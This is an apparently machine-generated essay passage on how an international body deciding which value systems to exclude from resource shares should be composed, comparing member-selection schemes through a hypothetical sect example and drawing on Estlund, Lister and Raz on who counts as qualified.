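**Delegates of states.** The community began as a banned sect in a powerful country, whose government wants it excluded.

1. That government and its allies have 22 votes. Another 16 governments defend the community because they promote official religions of their own, and 22 have no firm view.
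2. The powerful government wins over 18 of the undecided with loans and promises of support on other matters.
3. The body excludes the community by 40 votes to 20.

Nobody has examined the design of the descendants. The condition never comes to a vote, because the government objects to the sect itself.

**Independent experts.** These members start with the evidence.

1. They inspect the design and confirm that the descendants could not leave.
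2. Most of them believe that a good life requires the freedom to revise one's beliefs.
3. They vote 44 to 16 for exclusion, on the ground that the community "instils beliefs before its members can assess them".

The facts are right, but the reason given would also condemn an ordinary strict religious upbringing. Nobody objects to the wording because few of the experts were raised that way.

**World lottery.** The members know nothing about the community until staff brief them.

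1. If the briefing describes "programmed believers", 42 members vote to exclude.
2. If it describes "children who are happy in their faith", only 30 do, and the community gets its share without conditions.

**Seats for moral traditions.** Twelve traditions have five seats each.

1. Seven traditions find the design repugnant, which would give 35 votes for exclusion.
2. Four of the seven run religious schools, and they fear that others will later use the same rule against them.
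3. Only 15 members vote to exclude, and the community gets its share without conditions.

**Two chambers.** Here there are 20 experts and 40 people chosen by lottery.

1. The experts confirm the facts and propose their broad ground about instilled beliefs.
2. The lottery chamber tries the wording on other cases. Several members had a strict religious upbringing and later left their faith, and they point out that the rule would condemn their parents.
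3. The experts redraft the rule to say that no party may create minds that are unable to leave it.
4. The lottery chamber tries again. Strict parents now pass, and so do monks who chose their vows as adults. But a company that designs a conscious AI assistant never to want other work would break the rule.
5. The members decide that the rule should apply to such companies too. Both chambers pass it by two-thirds, and the community can have its share if its descendants are able to leave.

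The mix does best here partly because the example includes members who notice the fault in the first draft. With different members, both chambers might have passed it. The condition is not neutral either, because a threat of exclusion can change what a community sincerely believes, for better or worse. Forethought notes that the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, after its president announced a revelation, and that most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

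### Rules that matter in any composition

Some rules would help whoever sits on the body. The table gives a recommendation on each and what supports it.

| Choice | Recommendation | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | No party to a case chooses a member who hears it | Evidence: in an experiment, arbitrators who believed one side had appointed them favoured it |
| Length of service | One long term, with no reappointment | Evidence: European Court judges criticised their own states more after such a change |
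| Recusal | Holders of the value system argue their case but do not vote | Evidence: judges at the International Court of Justice usually backed their home states |
| Random panels | Draw members by lot for each case, and require two panels to agree | Partly evidence: results in US appeals courts depend on who is on the panel |
| Voting | Secret votes, with published reasons and dissents | Mostly argument |
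| Supermajority | Majorities in four groups out of five | Argument |
| Counting traditions | Draw individuals by lot instead of listing traditions | Argument |
| AI developers and their governments | They give evidence but have no vote | Mostly argument |

Elections by governments are a weak substitute for the rule on appointments, since seats on the Human Rights Council often go uncontested. A better method might be to let many organisations nominate experts and then choose members from the nominees by lot.

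Random panels make vote trading difficult, because members do not know who will hear the next case. Requiring two panels to agree makes it less likely that a value system is excluded because of an unlucky draw. If a randomly drawn panel would exclude a system 30% of the time, two separate panels would both exclude it only 9% of the time. The requirement would also block some justified exclusions, since two panels would agree only 64% of the time to exclude a system that one panel would rightly exclude 80% of the time.

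Secret voting hides a member's vote from donors and trading partners, but also from the public. This loss of accountability matters less if members can serve only one term. Publishing the reasons for a decision matters more, as the French cases on religious dress suggest.

A body can require a supermajority to span several groups, such as regions, so that two large blocs cannot combine against the rest. But requiring too many groups to agree prevents almost every exclusion. Suppose 15 members sit in five groups of three and are each right 60% of the time. If an exclusion needs a majority in every group, the body will rightly exclude an unacceptable value system only 11% of the time. If four groups are enough, it will do so 42% of the time and wrongly exclude an acceptable one about 6% of the time. That is nearly as good as requiring 10 votes out of 15, and no single group has a veto. The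 rule still cannot stop a package deal that suits everyone, so the body must vote on each exclusion separately.

If every tradition gets one seat, a tradition could gain seats by splitting. Christianity, for example, could have one seat, or several if it divided into churches. Newberry and Ord describe a similar problem for individuals. Someone who is 90% sure of utilitarianism might divide that confidence equally among ten versions of it, at 9% each, and egoism, at 10%, would then count as their favourite theory. Allocating seats in proportion to followers would remove a tradition's reason to split.

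A lottery would seat value systems roughly in proportion to how many people hold them, without anyone having to list them. But a value system held by one person in a million would have only about a 0.1% chance of a seat in a chamber of 1,000. Because such a small group cannot count on a seat, it needs a right to be heard.

The best argument for giving AI developers or their governments a vote is that they could ignore a body that left them out. Their cooperation matters, but they could give it without a vote by agreeing to the procedure before anyone knows which value systems the body will consider. Forethought notes that the result of bargaining depends on how power is distributed and what happens if the parties fail to agree. They should therefore reach the agreement before any one of them is strong enough to do without it.

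Denying developers a vote is not enough if they also train the system that enforces the body's rulings. Meta kept the power to rewrite the rules that its Oversight Board applied. A developer could in effect rewrite the body's rules, less visibly, by changing how the system interprets them. The body would need its own engineers with access to that system.

### Choosing the choosers

Whoever picks the members has already decided whose judgment counts. In *The Truth in Political Liberalism*, David Estlund (2012) examines a version of this problem in Rawls, who held that political coercion needs a justification acceptable to all reasonable people. Without the word "reasonable", Estlund says, a Nazi ideologue could defeat any justification by objecting to it. But including it means someone has to say who counts as reasonable or, in Estlund's more neutral term, "qualified".

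Estlund (1998), in *The Insularity of the Reasonable*, argues that the principle must pass its own test, so the qualified people must accept the definition of who is qualified. If the definition were "all redheads", many redheads would reject it as absurd. A group passes only if every member recognises all the members, and nobody else, as qualified. Many groups could pass, such as the Branch Davidians, an American religious sect whose members might well recognise only one another. Agreement within a group therefore cannot establish that it is the right group. Estlund concludes that the principle must be true, not merely acceptable to the people it selects. Siscoe and Schaefer disagree, arguing that Rawls's theory can avoid taking a position on truth.

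Lister (2010), in *Liberal Foundations of Democratic Authority*, doubts that a sensible group could pass the test. Suppose there are seven views in a row, and people regard only views within two places of their own as reasonable. If views 2 to 6 qualify, people who hold views 2 and 6 reject each other's views. If only views 3 to 5 qualify, everyone in the group accepts the others' views, but people who hold view 3 also accept views 1 and 2, which are outside the group. Estlund answers that accepting the true definition of "qualified" is part of being qualified. This removes the conflict, but it does not help founders who disagree about which definition is true.

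Even founders who had the right definition would face another of Estlund's questions. "You might be correct", he writes of people who claim to know best, "but what makes you boss?" (Estlund, in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, is arguing that knowledge alone does not give anyone the right to rule.)

The most promising practical reply is to give members votes rather than vetoes. Rawls's principle has to screen people because one qualified person's objection is enough to defeat a proposal. A majority vote can tolerate some members with terrible values. If 1% of the world's adults hold an abhorrent view, a chamber of 300 chosen by lottery will include about three of them, and three votes will rarely change the result. The founders therefore don't have to judge anyone's values before the body meets. They still have to decide that every adult should have an equal chance of selection,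 which someone who believes in rule by priests would reject, and they still leave out future people and digital minds.

A further reply is that an imperfect starting point is acceptable if later members can correct it. They could change the selection rules and hear new applications from those earlier members excluded. This is another reason to keep forfeited shares in reserve and to reject any enforcement system that makes the first ruling permanent.

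Joseph Raz objects to screening people by their views because unreasonable people's lives matter, and political decisions affect them, as much as anyone's. Lister replies that unreasonable people keep their votes and freedom of speech even if others may disregard their objections. That reply works for a democracy, but not for a body whose rulings can take away a party's voice altogether.

Lister also points out that a rule requiring agreement needs a default for when people disagree. For a body that decides which values to exclude, the default could be to admit the value system or to exclude it. Admission is the better default only if enforcement can confine a dangerous party to its own share.
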